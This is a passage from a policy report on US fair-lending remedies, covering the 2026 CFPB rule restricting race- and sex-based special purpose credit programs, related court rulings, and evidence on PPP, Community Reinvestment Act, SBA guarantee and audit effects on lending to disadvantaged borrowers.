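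Under those standards, a for-profit lender could require participants to share a race or sex if it had a written plan and found that the people it wanted to help probably would not get the credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. Wells Fargo, for example, set aside $150 million in 2022 to lower mortgage rates for Black customers.

These programs were rare before 2021 and remained a small part of the market. The CFPB reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, acquired about 15,000 special purpose loans in 2023, or 0.8% of their purchases. A consumer group counted 57,282 such loans from 2022 to 2024, with $81.9 million in subsidies, or about $1,430 per loan. Neither count shows how many of the programs used race.

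### What the 2026 rule forbids and narrows

Since July 21, 2026, a for-profit lender may not use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose program. The ban also covers programs in which a for-profit lender only participates, so a charity probably cannot avoid it by paying a bank to make the loans. The old standards still apply to loans made before that date.

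A program can still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but the conditions are much stricter:

- The written plan must give evidence of need and explain why the lender's own standards would exclude these people.
- The plan must explain why a program without the protected attribute would not work.
- The people in the program must be ones the lender would actually refuse. It is no longer enough that they would pay more.
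- For each participant, the lender must have evidence that, without the program, the person would not get the credit because of that attribute.

The last condition is nearly impossible to meet. Consumer advocates pointed out that a lender would have to say it would otherwise break the law, for instance by refusing people because of their religion. The CFPB replied that a lender seeking an exemption from the Act's central ban should have to explain why it needs one. That reply justifies demanding evidence but does not explain how a law-abiding lender could produce it. The only example left in the official commentary is an energy-saving program for the elderly, and lenders may already favor elderly applicants without the exemption.

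Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the standards for government and nonprofit programs have not changed. Race-neutral programs also remain lawful. Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could target majority-minority or low-income census tracts. It answered that a program open to everyone regardless of race does not need the exemption, provided that its criteria "are not proxies or pretexts for a prohibited basis." Targeting low-income tracts should be safer than targeting mostly Black ones, because the new commentary treats a neutral criterion as discrimination if someone chose it intending to help or harm people by race.

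### The withdrawn guidance

Federal agencies have also withdrawn the documents that encouraged lenders to start these programs. In December 2020, during Trump's first term, the CFPB issued an advisory opinion on what a written plan should contain and what research could show a need. It withdrew the opinion on June 17, 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission* (2026) explains that the opinion conflicted with the new rule. It adds that official encouragement of race-based lending might be unconstitutional, because courts can treat private conduct as the government's own if the government significantly encouraged it.

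Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department had assured lenders that a special purpose program complying with the credit law could also comply with the housing law, but it withdrew two related documents in September 2025. Without that assurance, even a nonprofit takes a legal risk if it limits mortgages to one race.

In August 2026, the FDIC, NCUA, OCC, CFPB, HUD, DOJ, and FHFA withdrew a 2022 joint statement that had encouraged the programs. Their *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) argues that both laws expressly protect individuals from discrimination, and that a general wish to remedy discrimination in society cannot justify a race-based policy. The Federal Reserve withdrew the statement separately.

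### The case for and against the new rule

The CFPB argues that a program for one race necessarily discriminates against everyone else, and that Congress allowed this only for people who would "effectively be denied credit" without it, a phrase from a 1976 congressional report. The agency found no credit market today in which people cannot get a loan because of their race or sex, and it attributes this to 50 years of anti-discrimination law. If people lack credit for another reason, such as inexperience with borrowing, it wants lenders to base programs on that reason.

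Opponents answer that Congress knew the exemption would let lenders consider race, and that only Congress can decide the exemption has served its purpose. They note that the congressional reports discussed these programs under the heading "Affirmative Action Programs." They also accuse the CFPB of inconsistency for relying on the Act's history here but dismissing it when removing disparate impact from the regulation. The CFPB responds that "special social needs" is open-ended and that Congress told the regulator to set the standards, so the history is a reasonable guide to using that discretion.

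The strongest point in the rule's favor is that the Act does give the regulator that power. The rule is weakest where it counts a need only if lenders refuse people because of their race. Such refusals were already illegal when Congress expanded the Act in 1976, so under this reading the exemption for race would have been almost useless from the start. The courts have not settled the question.

ICBA's *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026), from a trade group for community banks, warns that programs without race or sex as criteria will be less effective in underserved areas. The leakage figures above support that view if the goal is to help a racial group. The CFPB replies that a lender can open its program to all disadvantaged borrowers and keep much of the benefit, but concedes that a redesigned program may work less well.

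### Court rulings on race-based government aid

When the government pays the subsidy, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also applies. The government may treat people differently by race only if it has a compelling reason and the measure is narrowly tailored. Courts call this test strict scrutiny, and few programs pass it.

In *Vitolo v. Guzman*, Antonio Vitolo, a White restaurant owner, sued over the rules for a fund of nearly $29 billion that Congress created in 2021 for restaurants hurt by the pandemic. For the first 21 days, the Small Business Administration gave priority to certain owners, including women and people who were "socially and economically disadvantaged," according to the ABA Journal's *US can't consider race or sex in distributing pandemic funds to restaurants*. The agency presumed that members of listed groups, such as Black, Hispanic and Native Americans,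 were socially disadvantaged. Other applicants had to prove it with evidence about themselves, according to Justia's *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021).

The trial judge sided with the government. Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks SBA's COVID-19 Loan Priority For Minorities* (2021) reports that he found the government had shown a compelling interest in stopping the effects of historical discrimination, and that Vitolo had failed to rebut it. A divided appeals court reversed. Judge Thapar wrote for the majority in *Vitolo, et al. v. Guzman* that the government may not allocate limited relief funds by race or sex. The court ordered the agency to fund Vitolo's application, if it qualified, ahead of all later ones.

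The majority also thought the racial categories were too crude. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the majority's example of two friends with failing restaurants, one Indian and one Afghan. The Indian owner would get priority and the Afghan owner would not, because the agency's list included people from the Indian subcontinent. The government had argued that minority owners struggled to get credit. Thapar thought the obvious alternative was to give priority to every owner who had been unable to get credit, whatever their race. A subsidy for people with thin files would likewise be based on a credit problem rather than race.

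In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee reached a similar result in *Ultima v. USDA*, which concerned a program that reserves government contracts for disadvantaged firms. The judge barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that owners from certain racial groups were disadvantaged. The agency then asked owners who had relied on the presumption to describe in writing how discrimination had affected them. The ruling against racial classification therefore led the government to collect more personal information, since a written account of discrimination at work or school reveals more about an owner than a ticked box does.

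The CFPB cites two further rulings from Texas in 2024, *Nuziard* and *Strickland*, along with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. Defenders of special purpose programs argue that the admissions ruling does not extend to lending, and that equal protection restrains governments, not private banks. A bank lending its own money is indeed not the government, although other civil rights laws may still apply to it. That argument would not protect a public subsidy, because the government would be choosing the racial group and paying for the loans.

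Defenders also argue that race-neutral aid cannot repair the damage that governments did by discriminating by race. One commenter on the 2026 rule wrote that only 2% of the $120 billion in housing that the federal government subsidized between 1934 and 1962 went to non-White Americans. Courts are more receptive to evidence that a specific program discriminated than to evidence of discrimination across society. A government that wants to subsidize loans by race would therefore have to document what it or its lenders did, to whom, and why race-neutral aid would not be enough. It would need old loan records that identify people by race.

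Most public funders will choose a race-neutral criterion instead, and must then be careful how they use their own evaluations. Suppose a funder learns that its districts reach only 40% of Black borrowers and redraws the map to include more. The new map would narrow the gap further, but the funder's reason for drawing it could be evidence that the map is a proxy for race. It is safer to choose a criterion that matches the cause of the refusals, such as thin credit files, and measure the effect on each racial group afterward.

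## What subsidy and guarantee programs have achieved

A criterion that matches the cause of the refusals helps only if lenders then make the loans. In 2020 the United States tested this with a program that removed all credit risk for lenders.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) in March 2020 to help small businesses keep paying their workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenders made the first loans on April 3, 2020, and the last approvals came in June 2021. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed about $800 billion in loans and promised to forgive them if borrowers maintained employment and kept paying certain other fixed expenses.

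The guarantee covered 100% of every loan. Loan size depended only on the firm's payroll, and the lender earned a percentage of the loan as a fee. Lenders therefore had almost no reason to care whether a borrower would repay. If wrong estimates of risk were the only reason lenders turned away Black owners, the program should have closed the gap.

Chernenko and Scharfstein (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*, found a large gap among Florida restaurants. They used state licenses to identify nearly every restaurant, including those that never applied, and voter records to find the owners' self-reported race. The table compares minority-owned restaurants with White-owned ones, and women-owned restaurants with all others.

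| Owners | Less likely to get any PPP loan | Less likely to get one from a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| Hispanic | 9.1% | About 10% |
| Asian | 2.2% (could be chance) | About 10% |
| Women | 4.2% | 5.4% |

Nonbank lenders, mostly fintechs, made up the shortfall for Asian owners but only part of it for Black owners.

Comparing restaurants in the same ZIP code cut the gap for Black owners from 25.0% to 19.8%. Restaurants were less likely to get a loan in areas with few bank branches and low incomes. Comparing restaurants of similar size, age and popularity cut the gap further, to 9.8%. Existing ties to a bank explained little of the remaining gap. White owners who already had a bank loan were more likely to get PPP money, but Black owners who had one were not.

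Chernenko and Scharfstein attribute much of the remaining gap to racial bias. In counties where White residents showed more explicit bias on an online test, Black owners were less likely to get a PPP loan from a bank. A one-standard-deviation increase in bias was associated with a drop of 13.9 percentage points in that likelihood. This is a correlation, but any other explanation would also have to account for why the same owners borrowed more from nonbanks.

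The SBA also made disaster loans directly to businesses during the pandemic, and Black-owned restaurants were no less likely to get those. This suggests the gap in forgivable loans came from the banks that issued them. The comparison is imperfect because borrowers had to repay disaster loans. A restaurant that had failed to get a forgivable loan had more reason to apply for a disaster loan, which could hide a gap in the direct program.

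### What automation changed

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied which lenders made PPP loans to Black-owned firms nationwide. They estimated owners' race from names and locations for 4.2 million loans and checked the results on borrowers who had stated their race. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans made by fintechs, 6.2% of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3% of those made by small banks. Fintechs made 17.4% of all PPP loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms.

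Fintechs differ from banks in many ways, so banks that changed their own process provide a better test. During the program, some smaller banks handed the processing of their PPP applications to an outside software firm. Compared with similar banks that did not, they raised the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, from 4.4% to about 10.4%. Among loans of similar size to similar firms, the increase was 4.3 points.

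Processing costs are part of the explanation. Suppose the lender's fee is 5% of the loan and processing an application by hand costs $600. A loan of $8,000 brings in $400 and loses money, while a loan of $100,000 brings in $5,000. Software that cuts the processing cost to $100 makes the smaller loan profitable too. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans, so a fee based on loan size gave lenders a reason to serve them last.

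Automation also leaves less to employees' discretion. Some lenders received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications, and employees had to decide which to process first. Automating a bank's process had a larger effect on lending to Black-owned firms in areas with more anti-Black bias, as one would expect if employees had been processing those firms' applications last.

This software checked payrolls and other paperwork. It did not predict default, because no PPP lender needed to. The study therefore gives a reason to audit the steps around a lending model, but it cannot show whether algorithmic scoring is fair.

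Researchers disagree about how much of the racial gap in PPP lending came from lenders' decisions. Using a 2020 survey of small businesses, *Applications or Approvals* reports that Black-owned firms were 8.9 percentage points less likely than similar White-owned firms to get a PPP loan. It attributes about 55% of this gap to Black-owned firms being less likely to apply, leaving about 4 points for unequal approvals. The paper also attributes Black borrowers' greater use of fintech lenders entirely to where they applied.

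Howell and colleagues found evidence against that last point. Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed PPP applications to banks and fintechs almost at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan, while fintechs showed no gap. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender. Because the routing was nearly random, this is stronger evidence on approvals than the survey, though only for firms that used the marketplace. The survey is more informative about owners who never applied.

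Both sets of results point to three obstacles that a guarantee cannot remove: some owners do not apply because they expect a refusal, very small loans are not worth a bank's time, and some employees process other applications first. A funder could address the small-loan problem by paying a flat fee per loan, but the other two call for outreach to owners and checks on how lenders handle applications.

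The choice of lenders matters too. In the third round of the program, in 2021, the government gave priority to institutions with closer ties to minority communities. Chernenko and Scharfstein found that the gap for Black-owned restaurants narrowed and was no longer wider in counties with more bias. The priority may not fully explain these changes, because by then the first rush of applications was over.

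### The Community Reinvestment Act at the eligibility cutoff

Regulators consider a bank's rating under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 when the bank wants to merge or open a branch, though the Act pays banks nothing. A loan helps the rating if it goes to a census tract where the median family income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding area. Loans to lower-income borrowers can also count.

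Several studies use this cutoff to measure the Act's effect. If the area median is $76,400, the cutoff is $61,120. A tract with a median of $61,000 qualifies and one with $61,300 doesn't, though the two are probably similar otherwise. If banks lend noticeably more in the first tract, the Act is the likely reason.

Bhutta (2008) used this method on mortgage applications and estimated that the Act raised bank lending by about 4% from 1994 to 1996 and 8% from 1997 to 2002, after regulators had strengthened the rules. The increase came mainly in large metropolitan areas, where banks faced the most scrutiny. A later version, *The Community Reinvestment Act and Mortgage Lending to Lower Income Borrowers* (Bhutta 2011), found little effect on average across all areas and years, but again found a significant one in large metropolitan areas in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

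The Act seems to help small businesses too. Kim, Lee and Earle (2021) studied lending from 2004 to 2016 and found that eligibility increased the number of small-business loans in a tract by about 3% to 7% and their total value by 6% to 10%.

These effects are modest, and not every study finds one. Ding and Nakamura (2020), in *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone*, review another cutoff study that found no increase in credit. They also note that the method measures the effect only near the cutoff, and banks may respond differently in much poorer tracts. The earliest estimate they review of the Act's effect on lending dates from 2001, 24 years after Congress passed the Act.

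### What happened when eligibility ended

Ding and Nakamura studied a change that affected tracts well beyond the cutoff. In 2013 the federal government split the Philadelphia area into two statistical areas, one containing the city and a neighboring county and the other containing three wealthier suburban counties. The city's area had a much lower median income than the old combined area, so from 2014 its cutoff fell from $61,120 to $43,360, and over a third of its eligible tracts lost their status although nothing in them had changed. In the suburbs the cutoff rose to $76,320, and the number of eligible tracts tripled.

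The researchers compared lending in tracts whose status changed with lending in tracts whose status didn't, before and after the change. Where eligibility ended, the banks covered by the Act made 10% to 20% fewer home-purchase loans, with a larger drop for minority borrowers. Nonbank lenders, which the Act does not cover, replaced about half of the lost loans. The remaining fall in total lending was too small to distinguish from chance in comparisons between tracts.

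This is the best available test of whether extra lending outlasts the incentive. Banks had been subject to the Act for 37 years, yet after eligibility ended, lending fell by at least as much as the increases Bhutta estimated. There is no sign that banks kept making the loans the Act had encouraged.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert expect lending to continue after a subsidy ends because the bank has learned that the borrowers are safer than it thought. The Philadelphia result does not refute them, because by 2014 banks already had long records of lending in those tracts and may no longer have been overestimating the risk. Loans that require more outreach, lower prices or counseling can cost a bank more even when it estimates the risk perfectly, and the bank will cut back on them when the reward disappears.

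Lending hardly changed in the newly eligible suburban tracts. Ding and Nakamura suggest that borrowers there already had enough credit and banks were cautious at the time. A funder would get little from extending an incentive to places like these.

Regulators assess a bank under the Act in the areas where it has branches and takes deposits, so banks can also respond by leaving an area. *Branching Out Inequality*, by Cespedes, Jiang and colleagues, found that banks withdrew branches from lower-income areas to avoid the Act's requirements, and did so more as nonbank competitors grew. An obligation that applies to only some lenders can therefore reduce the number of lenders willing to serve an area.

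### The Act's current rules

Banks still operate under Community Reinvestment Act rules from 1995. Regulators adopted a replacement in October 2023, but a federal court in Texas blocked it on March 29, 2024, before it took effect, according to *Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On July 31, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asked the court to cancel the 2023 rule for the banks they supervise, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026).

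The two agencies also proposed changes to the 1995 rules that day, mainly to the size limits that determine which tests a bank faces. The figures come from *The 2026 OCC/FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Covington.

| Bank category | Assets under current rules | Assets under the proposal | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under $412 million | Under $1 billion | Lending |
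| Intermediate | $412 million to $1.649 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | Lending and community development |
| Large | $1.649 billion or more | Over $10 billion | Lending, services and investment |

*Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend* (Sweet, 2026) reports that only 86 banks, about 3% of the total, would still face all three large-bank tests under the proposal. The comment period closed on October 13, 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, so the state-chartered banks it supervises would stay under the 1995 rules.

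Every bank would still face a lending test, so the proposal should affect loans less than the loss of eligibility did in Philadelphia. But banks with assets between $1.65 billion and $10 billion would no longer have to collect and report data under the Act, which would make any change in lending harder to detect. Examiners would look at consumer loans only if these made up more than half of a bank's retail lending or the bank asked them to. The Act would therefore give most banks no reason to change a model that scores applicants for credit cards or car loans.

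### Federal Housing Administration insurance

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) has insured mortgage lenders against default since 1934, and borrowers pay the premiums. The insurance makes it easier to lend to people with small down payments or weaker credit records, and these loans are popular with first-time and lower-income buyers.

The Philadelphia study provides indirect evidence of what the insurance does. In the tracts that lost eligibility under the Community Reinvestment Act, FHA loans became more common, mostly because nonbanks made more of them. The insurance probably helped these lenders replace some of the banks' missing loans. But FHA mortgages generally cost more than conventional ones and default slightly more often, so some borrowers may have kept access to credit but paid more for it. The study cannot show how many of them would have had no loan without FHA insurance.

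### Small Business Administration guarantees

Congress created the SBA in 1953. Its main program, 7(a), guarantees part of a business loan for owners who cannot get credit on reasonable terms elsewhere. The agency normally covers up to 85% of losses on loans of $150,000 or less, and up to 75% on larger ones. If a borrower defaults on a 75% guaranteed loan with $50,000 outstanding, the SBA bears $37,500 of the loss and the lender $12,500.

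*Loan Guarantees and Credit Supply* (Bachas, Kim and Yannelis, 2019) uses the drop in the guarantee rate at $150,000 to estimate how strongly lenders respond. Many more loans fell just below that amount than would be expected if the guarantee made no difference to lenders, in which case loan sizes would follow a smooth curve around it. The cluster disappeared in 2009 and 2010, when the government raised the guarantee to 90% for loans on both sides of the threshold. Lenders were responding to the difference in guarantee rates, and they stopped when it was removed.

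To turn the cluster into an estimate of lending, Bachas and colleagues calculate the value of the guarantee to the lender. As a share of the loan, it is:

Γ = γπ − σ

To a lender, a Small Business Administration guarantee is worth the share of the loss it covers times the chance that the lender has to write the loan off, minus the fee the lender pays. With an 85% guarantee, a 10% chance of loss and a 2% fee, the guarantee is worth 8.5% − 2%, or 6.5% of the loan. Bachas and colleagues estimate that raising this value by one percentage point increases the average loan by about $19,000.

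Raising the value of the guarantee by one point requires a much larger increase in coverage. If the chance of loss is 10%, the SBA has to cover another 10% of losses. If the chance is 5%, it has to cover another 20%.

If the estimate is right, guarantees are a cheap way to expand lending. Suppose guaranteeing a $150,000 loan costs the SBA nothing on average, because fees cover the losses. Raising the guarantee's value by one percentage point would increase the loan to $169,000 and cost the SBA 1% of that, or $1,690, which is about 9 cents for each extra dollar of credit.

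There are good reasons to doubt the figure. In *Loan Guarantees and Credit Supply*, slides commenting on the study, Indarte (2019) calls the response "huge" because a lender would be adding $19,000 to a loan for a gain of about $1,500. The cluster consists largely of loans that lenders would have made somewhat larger but kept at or below $150,000 to get the better guarantee. The estimated increase in lending comes from a model of what lenders would do if the guarantee improved for everyone. It also concerns the size of loans to approved applicants, so it cannot show how many refused applicants a better guarantee would help, or their race.

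### Cheap capital for community lenders

The Emergency Capital Investment Program lowers a lender's cost of funding. Congress created it in December 2020 for banks and credit unions that serve poorer communities, and the Treasury invested more than $8 billion in them, mostly in 2022. A lender pays at most 2% a year on this money. The rate can fall to 0.5% if the lender does enough additional lending to target borrowers, such as people with low incomes.

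A lender with $10 million from the program saves $150,000 a year from the lower rate. If it has to make $40 million in extra loans to earn that rate, the annual saving is less than 0.4% of the value of those loans, which is too little to change a lender's mind about a risky applicant. The capital itself may matter more, because a bank that needs $1 of capital for every $10 of loans could use the $10 million to support $100 million in lending.

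Loan growth at these lenders is a poor measure of the program's effect. The lenders chose to apply and already served such borrowers, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. A convincing evaluation would compare them with similar lenders that applied and were narrowly rejected, and would check whether the new borrowers had already been borrowing elsewhere.

### Loans that lenders would have made anyway

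An incentive that covers every eligible loan mostly pays for loans that lenders would have made anyway. Suppose a funder pays $500 for each loan in a set of districts, and lending there rises by 8%, as bank mortgage lending did in the later period that Bhutta studied. For every 100 loans that lenders would have made without the program, the funder pays for 108. It spends $54,000 to get 8 extra loans, or $6,750 per extra loan.

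| Increase in lending | Cost of each extra loan |
|---|---|
| 4% | $13,000 |
| 8% | $6,750 |
| 20% | $3,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 |

If only 30% of the extra loans go to the group the funder wants to help, an 8% increase costs $22,500 per extra loan to that group. How lenders respond can therefore affect the cost as much as the choice of districts does.

The Community Reinvestment Act lets a bank improve its rating by buying loans that other lenders made in poorer areas. The rule is meant to encourage lenders to make more of these loans by making them easier to sell. *Does Giving CRA Credit for Loan Purchases Increase Mortgage Credit* (Brevoort 2022) used the income cutoff for these areas to test the rule and found that it increased purchases but had no effect on the number of new loans, which makes it an especially clear case of waste.

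Programs have two main ways to limit such waste. One is to reward only growth in lending, as the Emergency Capital Investment Program does with its lower rate, though this still pays for growth that would have happened without the program. The other is to restrict support to people who cannot borrow elsewhere. SBA lenders must show that an applicant could not get the loan on reasonable terms without the guarantee. Bachas and colleagues found that very few firms with SBA loans had credit from several sources. This suggests that the requirement has some effect, although the check is done by the same lender that wants the guarantee.

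### Careless lending

A guarantee can lead a lender to accept risks it should refuse. The table applies larger guarantees to the earlier mortgage example, in which the lender earns 4 cents on each dollar repaid.

| Share of loss covered | Lender's loss on a default | Highest default risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cents | 9% |
| 50% | 20 cents | 17% |
| 75% | 10 cents | 29% |
| 85% | 6 cents | 40% |
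| 100% | Nothing | No limit |

A lender with a 50% guarantee still has a strong reason to screen applicants. With an 85% guarantee, it could profit from a group of borrowers even if more than a third of them defaulted.

In *Old Program, New Banks*, Bickmore, MacKinlay and Tellez (2024) studied SBA loans from 2010 to 2019 and found that online banks, which use technology to make lending decisions and don't need to meet borrowers, took advantage of this. Their loans defaulted about twice as often as those from other lenders, yet earned higher returns. The online banks charged more, and the SBA guaranteed an average of 4 percentage points more of each loan. Even when an online bank and another lender served the same firm in the same year, the online bank's loan had the higher guarantee. Online banks also made most of the loans clustered just below $150,000, so the estimate by Bachas and colleagues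 may describe them better than it describes ordinary lenders.

Others paid for part of these returns, because the SBA's fees depend on a loan's size and length, not its risk. For each $100,000 lent, the agency reimbursed online banks about $5,000 and other lenders about $2,000. Bickmore and colleagues estimate that the guarantee gave online banks a net subsidy of 2% of the loan, at the expense of other lenders and, in some years, taxpayers. The program needed government money from 2010 to 2013 and covered its own costs from 2014 to 2019. Fees that rise with a lender's past losses would reduce this transfer, but they would also make risky borrowers less attractive to lenders.

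The online banks reached places that other lenders neglect, lending about 30% more in the poorest third of counties than elsewhere. When a change in regulation made it harder to sell SBA loans to investors, these banks cut their lending, which suggests that their willingness to lend had driven the increase. But the increase did not come from more lending to minorities or women.

The closest evidence on how an algorithmic lender responds to a guarantee comes from Bickmore and colleagues, who found that fintech nonbanks behaved much like online banks. These nonbanks have been able to participate fully in the 7(a) program since May 2023. The studies of the Community Reinvestment Act and the main SBA estimate cover lenders in general and do not separate those that use algorithms from the rest. None of this research tracks whether a lender's model became more accurate for a group after a subsidy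 produced new repayment records.

A generous guarantee may even slow that learning. Bickmore and colleagues cite research showing that lenders collect less information about borrowers when defaults cost them less. Repayment records from the new loans are less useful if the lender has stopped recording how applicants differ.

The Community Reinvestment Act carries less of this danger because banks bear the losses on their own loans. Bhutta found some evidence that the extra loans went to riskier borrowers. But studies that Ding and Nakamura review found that loans made because of the Act performed no worse than other loans, such as subprime loans, and often better. Subprime loans did so badly in the 2008 crisis that matching their performance would be weak evidence that the Act's loans were safe. Still, the results are good evidence that the Act was not a major cause of the crisis.

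### Borrowers who default

Guarantees protect lenders, but borrowers can still lose a great deal. SBA borrowers generally have to use their own money first and pledge collateral, which the lender or the agency can take if the loan fails. A business that falls behind on a debt to the government also cannot get another 7(a) loan. If a guarantee leads to 100 extra loans and 10 of the borrowers default, the other 90 may be better off, but the 10 can lose their savings as well as their businesses. A program that counts only approvals would still count those 10 loans as successes.

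Extra credit can also prevent defaults. Burga, Cuba and colleagues (2025) used official records of every small-business loan in Peru to study a large loan guarantee program introduced there during the COVID-19 recession. They found that the guarantees increased lending, and that a 10% increase in credit lowered the share of borrowers who fell behind on payments by 5 percentage points among the smallest borrowers but only 1 point among the largest fifth. Microfinance institutions, which specialize in small loans, gave half of their guarantees to the smallest firms, so the choice of lenders mattered in Peru as it had in the PPP.

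The Peruvian loans helped firms survive a sudden loss of income, which is different from lending to people whom a model rejects in normal times. A firm can also use a new loan to stay current on an old one, which may only delay a default. To find out whether a subsidy helps the borrowers it brings in, a funder would have to follow them until their loans end and compare them with similar applicants who were refused.

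## How fast each remedy acts and how many borrowers it reaches

Waiting for loans to end also delays any improvement in the lender's model. A guarantee can get money to borrowers within weeks, but the lender learns little until those borrowers repay or default. An audit uses repayment records the lender already has, so the lender can change its model years sooner. Bouyamourn and Tolbert write that subsidies scale faster, which may be true of the first loans but probably isn't true of improvements to the model.

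### The stages of each remedy

The table gives a time for each stage. Most are estimates, because few lenders or funders publish a full timeline.

| Remedy | Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Access to the model and records | None for the lender's own team, 10 months for an outside monitor | Measured at Upstart |
| Audit | Data on race and sex | 1 week to 1 month | Estimate, using a proxy |
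| Audit | Testing | 1 to 2 months | Estimate, from the CFPB's 8-week schedule for examinations |
| Audit | Rebuilding the model | 1 to 3 months | Estimate |
| Audit | Approval and deployment | 1 to 6 months | Estimate |
| Subsidy | Funding | 1 to 12 months | Estimate |
| Subsidy | Rules | 2 weeks to 12 months | Estimate |
| Subsidy | Lender sign-up | 2 weeks to 12 months | Estimate |
| Subsidy | Lending | 11 months | Calculated for 108 loans at 10 a month |
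| Subsidy | Wait for repayment results | 24 months | The usual period over which scores predict default |
| Subsidy | Rebuilding, approval and deployment | 2 to 9 months | Same as for an audit |

On these figures, an audit changes lending decisions after 3 to 22 months. A subsidy produces its first loans after 2 to 36 months, but it takes 3 to 7 years to produce a better model.

The computation in an audit is quick. Gillis and colleagues allowed one hour for their search for a fairer model. Most of the time goes to people agreeing on access, cleaning the data, checking the new model and deciding whether to use it. The estimate assumes that the lender accepts the finding.

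A lender can shorten the two-year wait by making small, short loans or by counting early missed payments as a warning. Both give it weaker evidence, since someone who keeps up with payments for six months may still default on a longer loan in the second year.

The next table collects the dated cases. "Scheduled" means that the law sets a date that is still to come.

| Case | Period | Time | Basis |
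|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart, from an advocacy group's study to the announcement of a monitor | February to December 2020 | 10 months | Measured |
| Upstart, from that announcement to the end of the monitorship | December 2020 to March 2024 | 39 months | Measured |
| New York City's hiring-algorithm law, from passage to enforcement | Late 2021 to July 2023 | About 1.5 years | Measured |
| EU duty to look for bias in credit scoring, from law to application | 2024 to December 2027 | About 3 years | Scheduled |
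| US data on small-business borrowers, from law to first compliance | 2010 to January 2028 | More than 17 years | Scheduled |
| Paycheck Protection Program, from law to first loans | March to April 2020 | Under 5 weeks | Measured |
| Paycheck Protection Program, from first loans to last approvals | April 2020 to June 2021 | 14 months | Measured |
| Emergency Capital Investment Program, from law to most investments | December 2020 to 2022 | 1 to 2 years | Measured |
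| Bouyamourn and Tolbert's bank, if it learns once a quarter | 108 quarters | 27 years | Calculated from a model |

The Paycheck Protection Program is the best evidence that subsidies can act quickly, but its lenders bore no credit risk and learned little about that risk. Audits can stall even after the testing is done. Upstart's monitor had tested the company's model within about a year, but more than two years later the monitor and Upstart still disagreed about whether a fairer model was accurate enough. The longest delays came from writing and postponing rules, which can hold up either remedy.

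### How many lenders examiners reach

An audit helps only borrowers whose lender is audited. The CFPB began 28 fair-lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023, according to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). In some of these, examiners checked whether credit card issuers had searched for less discriminatory alternatives to their models, and told some lenders to start testing their scoring models for gaps between groups.

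Federal agencies cited 189 institutions that year for violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B. That is a poor count of biased models, because all five main financial regulators listed faulty notices to applicants among their most common findings. Referrals to the Justice Department for discrimination are a better measure. The agencies made 33 in 2023, up from 12 in 2020, and the CFPB made 18 of the 33. It made four in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026).

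The CFPB's capacity then fell sharply. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026), a review by the agency's inspector general, found that stop-work orders in February 2025 paused 274 examinations of all kinds. By January 2026, the CFPB's leaders had allowed staff to resume 14 of them and had approved 64 examinations for 2026, compared with 200 completed in 2024. The CFPB also plans to spend less than its usual eight weeks on each examination.

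The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations because they did not fit its new priorities. Its staff shrank by 679 people, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. The agency's proposal to cut its workforce by 67% is the subject of a lawsuit. The CFPB says the changes reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its legal authority.

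The CFPB's 28 fair lending reviews in 2023 equal about one in seven of its 200 examinations in 2024. If fair lending made up the same share of the 2026 calendar, the CFPB would run nine such examinations that year. These would not test models for disparate impact. Orrick notes that the CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on that doctrine, and now focuses on direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. A scoring model that does not use race as an input will rarely produce such evidence.

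### Lenders and vendors outside supervision

The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. It can examine companies in other markets only if they count as "larger participants" under its rules or if it issues an order finding that they pose a risk to consumers. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop using such orders. A medium-sized online company that makes personal loans may therefore have no federal examiner. The FTC can sue it but doesn't conduct routine examinations.

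Other federal agencies examine smaller banks and credit unions. State regulators supervise many nonbank lenders, but their powers vary by state. The CFPB used to join states in examining lenders that operate in several states, but GAO found that it has stopped. The CFPB also plans to give low priority to companies that states supervise adequately, but it has not identified those companies.

Fair-lending law covers institutions that provide credit but not companies that sell credit scores, according to Black and colleagues. An examiner can ask a bank to test the score it buys, and the bank can switch to another, but the bank usually can't rebuild the vendor's formula. This gap limits audits where their reach could be greatest, since repairing one score could change decisions at thousands of lenders.

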